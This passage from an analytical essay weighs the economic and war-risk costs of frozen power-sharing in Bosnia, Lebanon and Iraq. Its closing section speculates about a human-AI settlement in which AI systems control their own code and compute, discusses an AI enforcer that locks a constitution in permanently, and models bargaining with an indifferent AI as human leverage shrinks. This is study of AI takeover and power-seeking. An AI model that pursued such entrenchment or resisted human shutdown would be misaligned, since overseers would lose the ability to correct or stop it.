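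They extended their sample to seven and then ten years after the war and got similar results. Ten years is less than half the age of Iraq's arrangement, the youngest of the three. Their estimate is also a difference in level between countries, so it cannot explain a long decline under unchanged rules. Lebanon was sharing power when the scores began in 1996. If power-sharing lowered its score by 0.17 points, the first score already included that loss, and the fall since then needs another explanation or an effect that grows with time.

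### Voting for parties or for people

In *Power Sharing in Postconflict Societies*, Cammett and Malesky (2012) examined the parts of power-sharing separately and found that one of them, closed-list proportional voting, was associated with better government. In closed-list systems, voters choose a party, and the party decides which of its candidates take the seats. With open lists, voters can pick individual candidates. The study covered 53 civil wars that ended in a negotiated settlement, 25 of which led to closed-list voting.

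Cammett and Malesky argue that closed lists weaken patronage, because politicians whose careers depend on the party have less reason to win personal votes by handing out jobs. They also argue that disciplined parties can agree on national programmes. They expected reserved civil service posts, shared executives and vetoes to make government worse.

Better-run countries might choose closed lists in the first place, so Cammett and Malesky predicted each country's choice from the electoral systems used in its region. Countries tend to copy their neighbours' electoral systems, but a neighbour's system should not directly affect how well a country governs itself. Five years after the settlement, closed lists were associated with government effectiveness scores more than 0.5 points higher, corruption scores 0.7 points higher, literacy rates 30 percent higher and more public spending on health.

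The literacy result casts doubt on the comparison, because no voting system could teach that many people to read in five years. More likely, regions where closed lists are common, such as Latin America, already had better schools than regions where they are rare, such as South Asia. The same regional differences could explain the governance scores. War had also resumed before the fifth year in 22 of the 53 cases, so some governments in the comparison were weak because they were fighting.

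Iraq's experience does not fit the theory well. The country replaced closed lists with open ones before the 2010 election, officially to reduce corruption. Cammett and Malesky thought the change made politics more dangerous, but the World Bank's effectiveness score for Iraq kept rising until 2013. The effect of voting rules is still worth studying, because Iraq changed its rules with an ordinary law. If such changes improve government, a country could benefit somewhat without first persuading its parties to give up their shares.

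### Quotas, federalism and courts

*Powersharing and Democratic Survival* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2016) divided power-sharing into three types, using data on 19 kinds of rule in 180 countries between 1975 and 2010.

| Type | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Makes groups govern together | Reserved posts and seats, compulsory coalitions, vetoes |
| Dispersive | Hands powers to regions | Regional taxes, schools, police and elections |
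| Constraining | Limits what any government can do | Courts that can strike down laws, secure judges, religious freedom |

Graham and colleagues give Bosnia, Lebanon and Cyprus as examples of strongly inclusive systems. For each type of power-sharing, they estimated whether a democracy with more of it was more likely to still be a democracy five years later.

Constraining rules helped democracies survive everywhere. A typical democracy had a 93.3 percent chance of surviving five years, compared with 96.6 percent if these rules were one standard deviation stronger. Inclusive rules helped only in the ten years after a civil war, when an increase of the same size raised the chance of survival by 14.5 percent. Dispersive rules lowered the chance of survival by 39 percent in those years.

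The later effects of inclusive rules are more relevant to a frozen settlement. Graham and colleagues found no benefit from these rules in countries without a recent war, and a negative effect when they also excluded countries with a war in progress. They suggest that inclusive rules protect new democracies but may not be best in the long run, partly because fixed shares keep new parties out.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Graham and colleagues compared countries soon after a war with countries that had long been at peace, many of which had never had a civil war. They did not follow the same settlements over time. The post-war group was also small, with 22 spells of democracy. The published version, *Safeguarding Democracy* (2017), has 31 spells, covers the years up to 2015 and reaches broadly the same conclusions.

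The test also misses much of what people complain about. Graham and colleagues count a country as a democracy if it holds free and fair elections in which most men can vote, so Bosnia can qualify every year while its parliament repeatedly blocks reforms. They also rely mainly on written rules, so their data would barely capture Iraq's informal quota.

### Long-established democracies

Arend Lijphart's *Effective Government and Policy-Making* (2012) compares countries much further removed from war. It ranks 36 long-standing democracies by how widely they spread power among parties, from consensus democracies, with proportional voting and coalition cabinets, to majoritarian ones, where a single party usually governs alone.

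After allowing for population and level of development, Lijphart found that the average consensus democracy scored about 0.25 points higher than the average majoritarian one on government effectiveness and about 0.36 points higher on control of corruption. Its inflation was almost 3 percentage points lower. Its income per head grew slightly faster from 1981 to 2009 and about 0.3 percentage points a year slower from 1991 to 2009, but neither difference was statistically significant.

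Lijphart tested only whether consensus democracies did better, a lenient one-sided approach that halves the p-values. On the two-sided test that most researchers use, neither the effectiveness result nor the corruption result would be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Lijphart's findings point the opposite way from those of Haaß and Ottmann, even though both used the World Bank's corruption score. But the countries they studied are very different. Danish parties form a coalition after an election, and voters can change its members at the next one, whereas a Lebanese community keeps its posts whatever the result. Lijphart's evidence is therefore good evidence against the view that coalitions govern badly, but weak support for permanent ethnic shares.

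Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq are not among Lijphart's 36 countries. Because he included only countries that had stayed democratic, power-sharing systems that broke down, as Lebanon's did in 1975, could not lower the power-sharing average. Majoritarian systems that ended in coups were also left out, so it is unclear which type of system benefits from this selection.

Research on growth mostly concerns voting systems. Carl Henrik Knutsen's study of more than a hundred countries since the nineteenth century, cited by Lijphart, found faster growth under proportional voting. In a study of 85 democracies, Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini found larger budget deficits under proportional voting, but no clear effect on growth or corruption. Neither study separates the effects of proportional voting from those of group quotas or vetoes.

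### Counting articles

A defender of power-sharing could point out that most published research is favourable. Of Farag and colleagues' 373 articles, 229 reported positive effects, 45 negative effects, 19 both and 78 none (these add up to 371).

This count is nearly useless for judging long-run economic cost, because most of the articles are about something else. Farag and colleagues recorded positive effects mainly on peace, ethnic divisions, democracy and moderation, and they had no category for growth, public services or emigration. In the "other" category, negative effects outnumbered positive ones by 23 to 14.

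Most of the 78 articles that report no effects are about why countries adopt power-sharing rather than what it does, so they are not evidence that it makes no difference, either.

A count also gives every article one vote. Northern Ireland appears in 81 of the articles and Iraq in six, so the total mostly reflects which countries interest academics. Only 27 articles compare a large number of countries. Journals may also prefer positive findings, as Farag and colleagues acknowledge. For the three countries here, the record is much less favourable than the total suggests:

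| Country | Positive | Negative | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 22 | 12 | 7 |
| Lebanon | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Iraq | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Some articles count more than once in this table because they report several effects. Farag and colleagues conclude that temporary post-war power-sharing secures peace in the short term but has more negative effects in the long run.

### Quotas, war damage or foreign patrons?

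Defenders of power-sharing often accept that Bosnia and Lebanon are badly governed but blame something other than power-sharing.

Many defenders of power-sharing blame its problems on fixed group quotas. If the constitution names the groups and sets their shares, it cannot adapt when populations or loyalties change, and politicians have little reason to appeal to anyone outside their own group. These defenders prefer liberal rules, which leave the shares to voters. *The two faces of power-sharing* (Juon and Bochsler 2022) offers some support for this view, finding that power-sharing benefited democracy only partially, and only in its liberal form.

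Critics can reply that flexible rules did not prevent informal quotas or deadlock in Iraq. Once a party has jobs to hand out, it has a reason to insist on the same share next time, whatever the law says. A defender of flexible rules could fairly answer that Iraq's system is liberal in law but not in practice.

Fixed quotas do not always go with bad results. Belgium and Burundi both have fixed shares, yet Farag and colleagues found 14 articles reporting positive effects and one reporting negative effects in Belgium, and 12 positive and none negative in Burundi. Across the five countries they class as corporate, which have fixed shares, positive reports outnumbered negative ones by 59 to 22. Across the three they class as liberal, the count was 7 to 5. This evidence is crude, for the reasons above, but it counts against the idea that quotas alone do the harm. Salloukh argues that the Swiss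 and the Dutch had working states before they shared power, and the same may explain why Belgium has done better than Bosnia.

Other defenders of power-sharing blame the war for poor government. This is their strongest argument against the corruption estimates, because countries with wider wars were more likely to share power and no one has fully separated the effects of war from those of power-sharing. The argument is weaker for Lebanon, whose government effectiveness score fell mostly long after the civil war ended, though the 2006 war and the war in neighbouring Syria may explain part of the fall.

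Foreign interference, by Syria and Iran in Lebanon's case, is a third explanation. Makdisi and Marktanner answered that sectarian government itself invites meddling. Critics can add that vetoes make meddling easier, because a foreign government can block a national decision by winning over just one party. This is plausible, but none of the cross-country studies described here measures how much support particular parties receive from abroad, so they cannot settle the question.

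### Beyond the first decade

Juon (2025), in *The long-term consequences of power-sharing for ethnic salience*, argues that lasting power-sharing has two opposite effects on ethnic salience, which is how much ethnicity matters to people in everyday life and politics. Sharing power in practice narrows the inequalities between groups, so ethnicity gradually becomes a less useful guide to who gets what. But living for years under rules that sort people by group keeps ethnicity in their minds.

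If Juon is right, a frozen settlement could reduce the original grievance and still preserve the divisions it was meant to manage. That would help explain why voters keep re-electing ethnic parties. It would not show whether the settlement had made the country poorer or more corrupt.

A better test of whether freezing does harm would compare countries that ended compulsory power-sharing with countries that kept it. Researchers would need to match the countries on income and war damage, then track corruption, tax revenue and growth for at least twenty years. South Africa would be an obvious case of a country that ended it. Its interim constitution of 1993 guaranteed large parties seats in the cabinet. The final constitution of 1996 did not make this guarantee permanent, and protected minorities mainly through individual rights, property rights and a strong constitutional court.

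Even this comparison would probably make leaving power-sharing look better than it is. Groups are more likely to give up guaranteed posts when they already trust the courts and one another, and countries with that much trust might have governed themselves well under either set of rules. South Africa is also a caution, since it has had some very serious corruption scandals without sectarian quotas.

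## Studies of war: the cost of a freeze against the risk of renewed fighting

Frozen power-sharing could be very costly and still be worth keeping if it prevented renewed war often enough. Economists have reasonable estimates of what civil wars cost, but whether a freeze is worth keeping depends mostly on how far power-sharing prevents them, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

### What a civil war costs

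Costalli and colleagues built synthetic controls for 20 countries that had civil wars between 1970 and 2008. In an average year of fighting, income per head was an estimated 17.5 percent lower than it would have been without war, and the average war lasted 9.5 years. The losses ranged from less than 1 percent in the Republic of Congo to 74 percent in Liberia. Without Liberia and Somalia (52 percent), the average loss would be about 12.5 percent.

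The 20 countries that Costalli and colleagues studied do not include Bosnia, Lebanon or Iraq. The study needed countries with many years of pre-war data and no recent foreign war, which rules out at least Iraq. It also found that wars cost more in countries with many ethnic groups. Costalli and colleagues suggest that war destroys trust between groups more than trust within them, which reduces trade across ethnic lines. If that is right, their estimate of 17.5 percent may be too low for an ethnically mixed country such as Bosnia.

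Other researchers have found smaller losses. Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of War*, used 150 years of data from 60 countries and found that an average war lowers output by close to 10 percent in the country where it is fought. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of War*, studied 115 conflicts and found that GDP fell by an average of 13 percent and had not recovered after a decade. The drop was larger in civil wars than in wars between states. In a study for the IMF, Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) put the loss at about 3 percent when a conflict starts and 7 percent five years later.

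Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define a war. Balima and colleagues include conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths a year but leave out isolated skirmishes. Costalli and colleagues include only wars that lasted at least three years. The larger figures are therefore a better guide to a return of the fighting of 1992–95 in Bosnia or 1975–90 in Lebanon.

Costalli and colleagues also counted losses only until the fighting ended, although much of the damage outlasts a war. Balima and colleagues found that output rises by about 3.9 percent in the five years after a conflict if peace holds, recovering about half of the loss. If fighting restarts within five years, output does not recover at all.

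Bosnia did far better than that at first. Its economy grew by an average of 24.5 percent a year in the first five years after the war, enough to roughly triple output. Growth was this fast partly because output was so low when the war ended. Aid worth about 20 percent of GDP a year also paid for much of the rebuilding, and private foreign creditors wrote off about 70 percent of what Bosnia owed them.

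Income figures do not count deaths. Bosnia's war killed about 100,000 people out of 4.4 million and drove about half the population from their homes. Lebanon's civil war killed an estimated 120,000 to 150,000 people in a country of fewer than three million. In Iraq, violence killed more than 50,000 civilians in 2006 and 2007 alone, according to Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles press and official reports. Using surveys of people over 50 in 41 countries, Balima and colleagues found that those who had lived through more years of war had worse physical and mental health and did worse on tests of memory and basic arithmetic.

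### How often wars start again

Published figures for how often civil wars recur range from about a quarter to more than 60 percent. Researchers count different things over different periods.

- Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2006), in *Post-Conflict Risks*, studied 68 post-war periods and found that 40 percent ended in a new war within ten years.
- Balima and colleagues found that about 40 percent of post-war periods ended within five years, using their lower threshold for violence.
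- Good Authority's *Why do countries relapse into war?* (2017), an article by the United Nations political scientist George Frederick Willcoxon, puts the share at about half within a decade, based on 109 post-war periods since 1970.
- Walter (2012), in *Conflict Relapse and the Sustainability of Post-Conflict Peace*, reports that 57 percent of countries with one civil war between 1945 and 2009 had another.
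- Gates, Nygård and Trappeniers (2016), in *Conflict Recurrence*, count 159 of 259 armed conflicts as having recurred.

GSDRC's *What's in a figure?*, a research summary, gives the lowest figure for how often war returns. It describes a recount of 49 countries over 40 years, in which war returned within five years in 13 countries, or about 26 percent, and later in another 12. About half had no second civil war.

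The yearly risk is more useful than these totals for judging a settlement that is already decades old. If a share R of countries relapse over n years, the average annual war risk is:

annual risk = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

| Years since the war ended | Countries that relapsed | Annual war risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (Collier and colleagues) | 23 percent | 6.3 percent |
| 5–10 (Collier and colleagues) | 17 percent | 3.1 percent |
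| 1–5 (GSDRC) | 13 of 49 | 6.0 percent |
| 6–40 (GSDRC) | 12 of the other 36 | at least 1.2 percent |

The last figure is a minimum because many of these wars ended too recently to be observed for 35 more years. If the average country was observed for only 15 years after the fifth, the annual risk would be about 2.7 percent. Collier and colleagues warn that the fall in risk they find within the first decade is not statistically significant, and they conclude that no part of the decade is safe. Risk does seem to decline over several decades, but the countries still at peace by then are partly a selected group, since the most fragile ones have already gone back to war.

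### Does power-sharing lower the risk?

The most direct test is *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (Gates, Graham and colleagues, 2016), which used the same inclusive, dispersive and constraining types as the research on democratic survival. Only constraining rules, such as independent courts, lowered the risk that civil war would start or recur. This result is unfavourable to the kind of power-sharing that Bosnia and Lebanon have.

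They argue that reserved cabinet posts protect leaders, while courts and civil liberties also protect ordinary people. This makes it harder for rebel leaders to recruit, because people have less reason to fear their government. The evidence on countries just out of a war is limited, however. Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017) find in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* that inclusive rules are common in such countries and constraining rules are comparatively rare. A country that can sustain independent courts soon after a civil war may also have already been less likely to relapse.

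Johnson, in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, reached a more favourable result by separating permanent deals from temporary ones. Johnson studied 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015, and checked whether each pair stopped fighting within six months and stayed at peace for five years. Power-sharing as a single category had no statistically significant effect. The breakdown looks very different:

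| Political power-sharing in the settlement | Predicted chance that the conflict ends |
|---|---|
| Permanent, written into the constitution | 94 percent |
| None | 58 percent |
| Temporary, until an election | 22 percent |

Johnson argues that a government keeps its army and usually wins the first election. Rebels who expect to lose therefore have a reason to return to war while they still have weapons, and a permanent guarantee removes that reason. Johnson names Lebanon and Bosnia as examples of permanent deals, so the study is the best statistical support for the idea that their rigidity helped to end the fighting.

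The effect may be smaller than it appears in the table. Only about 22 of the 124 settlements (18 percent) had permanent political power-sharing. Governments might also grant permanent guarantees mainly when they are serious about peace. Johnson looked for differences in the conditions that produce each kind of deal and found no clear pattern, but a government's sincerity is hard to measure. The test also ends after five years, so it does not show whether the guarantee still prevents war after thirty.

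*Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, a review of this research by Sambanis (2020), gives good reason not to trust any single result. Sambanis notes that researchers lack a good way to separate the effects of power-sharing from those of the conditions that lead governments to choose it. They also disagree about what to count. One study finds only nine cases of power-sharing after civil wars since 1945, and another finds 53.

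Small changes in the data can reverse a finding. Sambanis reran a well-known analysis with a different list of civil wars and found substantial support for a claim that Gates and colleagues had rejected, that regional autonomy prevents renewed war. An earlier study had found that autonomy prevents war only if a government grants it before any fighting. After Sambanis and two co-authors corrected some of that study's data and looked only at post-war cases, autonomy granted before a war was associated with more renewed fighting.

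One result survived those corrections. Bringing excluded groups into the central government was associated with less renewed war, whether it happened before or after the first war. Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, also finds that sharing executive power reduces civil conflict, once the model accounts for governments sharing power in response to threats. If governments share power mainly with the groups most likely to fight, a simple comparison makes power-sharing look less effective than it is.

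Leaders' behaviour also matters more than constitutional rules. In *Power Sharing*, Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019) found that formal rules affect the risk of ethnic conflict mostly by changing whether groups govern together in practice. This helps make sense of Iraq, where the parties have no written quota and have sometimes shared posts without sharing control.

Collier and colleagues conclude that political design is "somewhat subsidiary" to an outside military presence and economic recovery in preventing renewed war. In their estimates, doubling peacekeeping spending lowers the risk of war within ten years from 40 to 31 percent. *Why Peace endures* (Caplan 2017) cites Virginia Page Fortna's finding that, after the Cold War, United Nations peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by about half. Foreign troops, rather than the power-sharing settlements, may therefore have kept the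 peace in any of the three countries.

### Violence under the three settlements

| Country | Mainly domestic fighting | Mainly external fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, since 1995 | No war | No war |
| Lebanon, since 1990 | Nahr al-Bared refugee camp, 2007; street fighting, May 2008 | Israel and Hezbollah, 2006, 2023–24 and 2026 |
| Iraq, since 2003 | Sectarian war, 2006–08; war with Islamic State, 2014–17 | Invasion and occupation, 2003–11; effects of the 2026 war with Iran |

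Bosnia has the best record of the three, with no war in 31 years. Sambanis found that regional autonomy is associated with a higher risk of renewed war when outsiders had supported the rebels. That made Bosnia a poor prospect, because Serbia had strongly backed its Serb region during the fighting. Bosnia's income was a more favorable sign, and Collier and colleagues describe the country as less alarming than Liberia or the Democratic Republic of Congo.

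Dayton kept the peace with the help of foreign troops and officials. About 60,000 NATO-led troops arrived after the agreement, and a much smaller EU-led force took over in 2004. Foreign officials could also remove politicians who threatened the settlement. In October 2026 the acting High Representative warned that Bosnia could dissolve in practice, a sign that the risk has not gone away.

Bosnia's 31 years of peace are also weaker evidence of a low war risk than they seem. A country with a 1 percent annual risk of war would have a 73 percent chance of going 31 years without one, and a country with a 3 percent risk would still have a 39 percent chance. The record is strong evidence only against risks above about 9 percent a year, where that chance falls below one in twenty. It does not show whether Bosnia's settlement was very effective or moderately lucky.

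Lebanon has not returned to the war between communities that Taif ended. Domestic fighting since then has been brief. The country came closest to renewed civil war in May 2008, when fewer than 200 people were killed. The large wars have been with Israel. According to Phenomenal World's *Southern Questions* (2026), Hezbollah lost around 2,000 regular fighters before the ceasefire of November 2024, and Israel kept striking Lebanon almost daily for the next fourteen months. Israeli strikes also damaged Beirut's southern suburbs in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, as shown in a photograph published with Reuters' *Wars impose deep and prolonged economic costs on countries, IMF research finds* (2026).

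Lebanon's wars with Israel count against the claim that power-sharing has kept the country at peace, especially if a divided government left Hezbollah free to fight. They are not a failure of power-sharing in the usual sense, because Taif was never meant to prevent them. Peace treaties deal with external war directly. Kovac and Spruk estimate that the 1994 treaty with Israel raised Jordan's income per head more than 20 percent above what it would otherwise have been, though many other things changed in Jordan too.

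Lebanon's government has begun sending security forces to dismantle Hezbollah's positions in the south. If Hezbollah resists, its conflict with Israel could become the domestic war that Taif was supposed to prevent.

Iraq has the worst record of the three. Its parties were sharing out posts both when sectarian killing peaked in 2006 and when Islamic State took Mosul in 2014. Islamic State drew on foreign fighters and territory in Syria, but it grew out of an Iraqi insurgency and recruited among Sunnis who felt shut out of the government in Baghdad. Defenders of power-sharing can fairly argue that the real thing was never fully tried, because Nouri al-Maliki kept control of the armed forces despite the 2010 deal. Critics can answer that a quota is of little use if one leader can ignore it.

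Ottmann points out in *Peace for our time?* that most research measures only whether the parties to an agreement fight each other again, and so misses battles involving anyone else. Islamic State never signed a settlement, so by that test Iraq's arrangement might count as having held in years when thousands of Iraqis were dying.

The 2026 war came from outside Iraq and hurt it mainly by closing the strait that carried most of its oil. Gulf Times' *Fallout of wars* cites a UN official's estimate that the war cost Arab countries $186 billion and that one month of fighting lowered the region's GDP by around 6 percent. Iraq's share of that loss is weak evidence of the effects of *muhasasa*, because Kuwait depended on the same strait.

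### The break-even rule

A freeze costs something every year, while a war costs a great deal but only happens in some years. Multiplying the cost of a war by its probability makes the two comparable. In terms of income alone, a freeze pays if:

c < r × L

A freeze is worth keeping if c < r × L, where c is its yearly cost as a share of national income, r is the amount by which it cuts the annual risk of war, and L is the loss from one war, measured in years of income. If a war would cost five years of income and the freeze cuts the annual risk of war by 2 percentage points, the freeze saves on average 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 years of income each year. It is then worth keeping if it costs less than 10 percent of national income a year.

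The result depends heavily on L, and the studies support a wide range of values.

- If the loss is 17.5 percent a year and stops when a 9.5-year war ends, L is about 1.66 years of income.
- If the same loss lasts for 20 years, covering the war and roughly a decade after it, L is 3.5. Benmelech and Monteiro's finding of no recovery after a decade supports this version.
- If the war leaves income 38 percent lower for good, as in the average Yugoslav region, the total has no end unless later losses count for less. With a discount rate of 4 percent a year, L is 0.38 ÷ 0.04 = 9.5.

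The middle value is undiscounted, and at the same 4 percent rate it would fall from 3.5 to about 2.4. The highest value is probably also too high, because the 38 percent does not measure war damage alone. The table gives the cut in annual war risk, in percentage points, that a freeze would need to achieve to offset its cost.

| Yearly cost of the freeze | War costs 1.66 years of income | War costs 3.5 years | War costs 9.5 years |
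|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.2 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 5 percent | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| 9 percent | 5.4 | 2.6 | 0.95 |
| 15 percent | 9.0 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

The 9 percent row uses the World Bank's figure for Lebanon from before the 2019 collapse. That figure covers the cost of sectarian government as a whole, so the cost of the freeze alone could be much smaller.

A freeze can remove only the risk of war that would exist without it. In the first four years after a war, that risk is typically about 6.3 percent a year. If a freeze costs 9 percent of income a year and a war would cost 3.5 years of income, the freeze must cut the risk by about two-fifths to pay for itself, which is plausible. In years five to ten, it would have to cut the risk by more than four-fifths. After that, the typical risk is between 1.2 and 2.7 percent a year, so even a freeze that prevented every war would barely pay for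 itself, if at all.

Johnson's results fit this pattern. A 94 percent chance of lasting peace over five years implies an annual risk of about 1.1 percent, compared with about 10.2 percent for settlements without power-sharing. A cut of nine points a year would justify even the 15 percent cost in the table, on the lowest estimate of the damage from war. The nine-point figure overstates the benefit, because some of the failures were wars that never stopped. Even if the true cut were a third as large, permanent guarantees would be worth their cost for a country just coming out of a war like Bosnia's or Lebanon's, on all but the lowest estimate of the damage.

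Thirty years after a war, the case for keeping the same guarantees is weaker. Nobody has estimated how much they still reduce the risk of renewed fighting, which is typically lower by then. But a country that scrapped its settlement might face a higher risk than is typical. Bosnian Serbs, for example, would have a new reason to fight if they lost their Entity. The strongest argument for keeping Dayton is therefore the danger of dismantling it, rather than the general danger of civil war.

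### Counting the dead

So far the rule counts only the income lost in a war, which leaves out most of what people fear about war. Economists often include deaths by estimating how much people or governments will pay to reduce the risk of dying. In rich countries, these estimates mostly value one prevented death at 50 to 150 times annual income per head.

If each death counts as 100 years of average income, a war that kills 2.3 percent of the population, as Bosnia's did, adds 0.023 × 100 = 2.3 years of national income to L. A war that kills roughly 5 percent, as Lebanon's did, adds roughly 5 years.

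| Loss of income from a war | Deaths | Total loss, in years of income | Cut in risk needed if the freeze costs 9 percent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | Not counted | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 3.5 years | 2.3 percent of people | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 years | 5 percent of people | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| 9.5 years | 2.3 percent of people | 11.8 | 0.76 |

Counting deaths makes a large difference to the case for a freeze, especially on the lower estimates of lost income. The numbers still leave out injuries, grief, rape and the loss of homes. Readers who think lives and money should not be on the same scale can instead use the table to ask how much income they would give up each year to avoid a given chance of those deaths.

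Bad government also kills people, and a fair comparison has to include those deaths. In August 2020, a store of ammonium nitrate exploded in Beirut's port and killed more than 200 people. Officials from several parties had known about the chemical for years. If each death is valued at 100 years of income, those deaths equal well under 1 percent of a year's national income. Poor hospitals, dirty water and generator fumes have probably killed more people, but nobody has worked out how many of those deaths are due to power-sharing.

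### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the harm done by the freeze and the risk of war as separate, but a badly governed country may be more likely to fight. Mack (2008) reports an estimate that a typical post-war country has a 42 percent chance of another war within ten years if its economy does not grow, and a 29 percent chance if it grows by 10 percent a year. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, each percentage point of lost growth adds about 0.2 points to the annual risk of war. A freeze that lowered growth by two points would therefore add about 0.4 points, which would cancel little of a 2.6-point cut in annual risk but two-fifths of a 0.95-point cut.

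The link between growth and war is disputed. Willcoxon's analysis in Good Authority found that fast growth is associated with a higher risk of war in the first months of peace and a lower risk only after about 20 months. By the seventh year, a country growing 5 percent a year has half the risk of one with no growth. Willcoxon found no link between the risk of war and income per head, whereas Collier and colleagues found a strong one. If growth matters mainly in the long run, stagnation is most dangerous in older peace settlements.

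The rule also treats the cost as the same every year, although lost growth builds up. Suppose a freeze lowers growth by half a percentage point a year and the economy never catches up. One more year of the freeze then costs 0.5 percent of income in every later year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, this adds up to 0.5 ÷ 0.04 = 12.5 percent of a year's income, which is more than the World Bank's 9 percent, even though the loss would be too small to notice in a single year's growth figures. The cost would be lower if the economy could catch up after a reform.

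The most important omission is that politicians rarely have to choose between a freeze and no settlement at all. They could keep the guarantees that prevent war and change the rules that do the most harm, for example by limiting vetoes to a short list of subjects. The question is then how much an attempt at reform would raise the risk of war.

Suppose a reform would recover a third of the 9 percent, or 3 percent of income a year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, that is worth 0.03 ÷ 0.04 = 0.75 years of income. If a war would cost 11.8 years of income, counting deaths, the reform is worthwhile as long as attempting it adds less than about 6 percentage points to the chance of war (0.75 ÷ 11.8), which is a fairly generous allowance for a one-time risk. But if the reform permanently raised the annual risk of war, it would stop being worthwhile at an increase of only about 0.25 points (0.03 ÷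 11.8). Reformers therefore have much more reason to worry about a lasting increase in the risk of war than about a temporary one during negotiations.

Research gives some guidance on which reforms are safer. Gates and colleagues' findings support adding protections such as independent courts before removing any existing ones. Sambanis reports that groups that have lost autonomy are more likely to come into conflict with the state, so abolishing Republika Srpska or the Kurdistan Region would be far riskier than changing how Bosnia's parliament votes or how Iraq fills its ministries.

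The evidence on when to reform is mixed. Willcoxon found that decentralisation goes with a lower risk of war for about five years and a higher risk after that, which is a reason to review a settlement once the immediate danger has passed. The temporary deals Johnson studied did much worse than no power-sharing at all, but they generally expired at the first election, when many rebels still had their weapons. A review twenty years later that needed each community's consent to change the rules would give the weaker side less to fear, though it would also leave every party with the veto that froze the settlement.

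## Theory: judging a frozen arrangement between humans and AI

Humans and advanced AI systems might one day reach a settlement that resembles frozen power-sharing. Suppose AI systems can do nearly all the work people do and pursue goals that partly conflict with human ones. To avoid a fight, the two sides divide power. Humans keep a switch that can cut electricity to the data centres. The AI systems get a guaranteed share of the world's computing capacity and control over their own code. Either side can block a law that affects it, and changing these rules requires both sides' consent.

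Nobody has made a frozen settlement between humans and AI, and the scholars who come closest to the idea discuss only parts of it. They mostly ask whether humans and AI could keep the peace, rather than what problems a lasting deal would cause. Judging such a deal by standards drawn from Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq therefore relies on an analogy that researchers have not tested.

### Proposals that come close

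In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Under present law, a company can switch off or retrain any AI whose goals differ from its own, so a capable AI would have reason to resist, and each side would do best by striking first. They think the gains from everyday trade could make peace worth more to both sides than victory.

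They give the example of a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40 percent. The range of acceptable splits shifts when one side grows stronger. If the AI side had a 90 percent chance of winning the same war, it could expect 72 percent from fighting and humans only 8 percent, so humans would have reason to accept a far worse deal.

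Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for an AI that could win with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, because even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain by leaving its less valuable tasks to them.

These rights would not amount to a freeze. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to them, such as a ban on AI systems improving their own abilities without human oversight. They also consider the objection that early rights could create a "point of no return" and reply that people would unite to override the rights after a serious attack. Lebanon gives some reason to doubt this, since its quotas survived an economic collapse and mass protests. But many parties were blamed for the collapse, and an attack by one side would probably produce more agreement.

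*Against Coercion* (2026) comes closer to a freeze. It proposes half of a frozen settlement, in which AI systems own their weights (the numbers that store what a trained AI has learned) and the computing resources they need, and nobody can take these rights away. By contrast, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI rights are compatible with a procedure for shutting down dangerous systems, much as human rights are compatible with due process.

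The closest match to mutual vetoes is an arrangement between countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes operating licences for chips that would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing capacity.

A settlement could also become much harder to change than any made so far. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill summarises a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely:

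1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It puts that AI in charge of the police and the army, or designs all military and police AI to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy it.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals.

MacAskill thinks two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AI systems. This would be difficult in a settlement between humans and AI because the enforcer would itself be an AI, and humans would have to trust it to police the others.

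Power-sharing arrangements changed through force in Lebanon, through the decisions of foreign officials in Bosnia, and through social change in the Netherlands. A worldwide settlement with an AI enforcer could prevent all three kinds of change. The enforcer could prevent the use of force, no outside power would supervise the settlement, and AI systems with fixed goals would not drift apart over generations as Dutch voters did.

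### Whether both vetoes would last

A human veto might survive on paper after the power behind it had gone. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between humans and an AI that does not care about them. Such an AI would agree to leave humans better off than they were before AI only if:

(1 − θ) + γ > xₕ

Here 1 − θ is the share of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation, and γ is the further share that humans could destroy in a conflict. Together they measure human leverage. The variable xₕ is the share of all resources that humans need to be as well off as before. In Mohseni's calculations, this share shrinks as technology improves, so if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, humans need a fifth of them.

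Suppose the AI would lose 30 percent of its output without people, and people could destroy another 5 percent. Human leverage is then 35 percent, which is more than the 20 percent of resources that humans need, so an acceptable bargain exists. If the AI later needs people for only 5 percent of its output and they can destroy only 2 percent, leverage falls to 7 percent and the bargain becomes impossible. It would become possible again if human productivity had risen twentyfold, because humans would then need only 5 percent of resources. If humans had no leverage, no increase in productivity would make a bargain possible.

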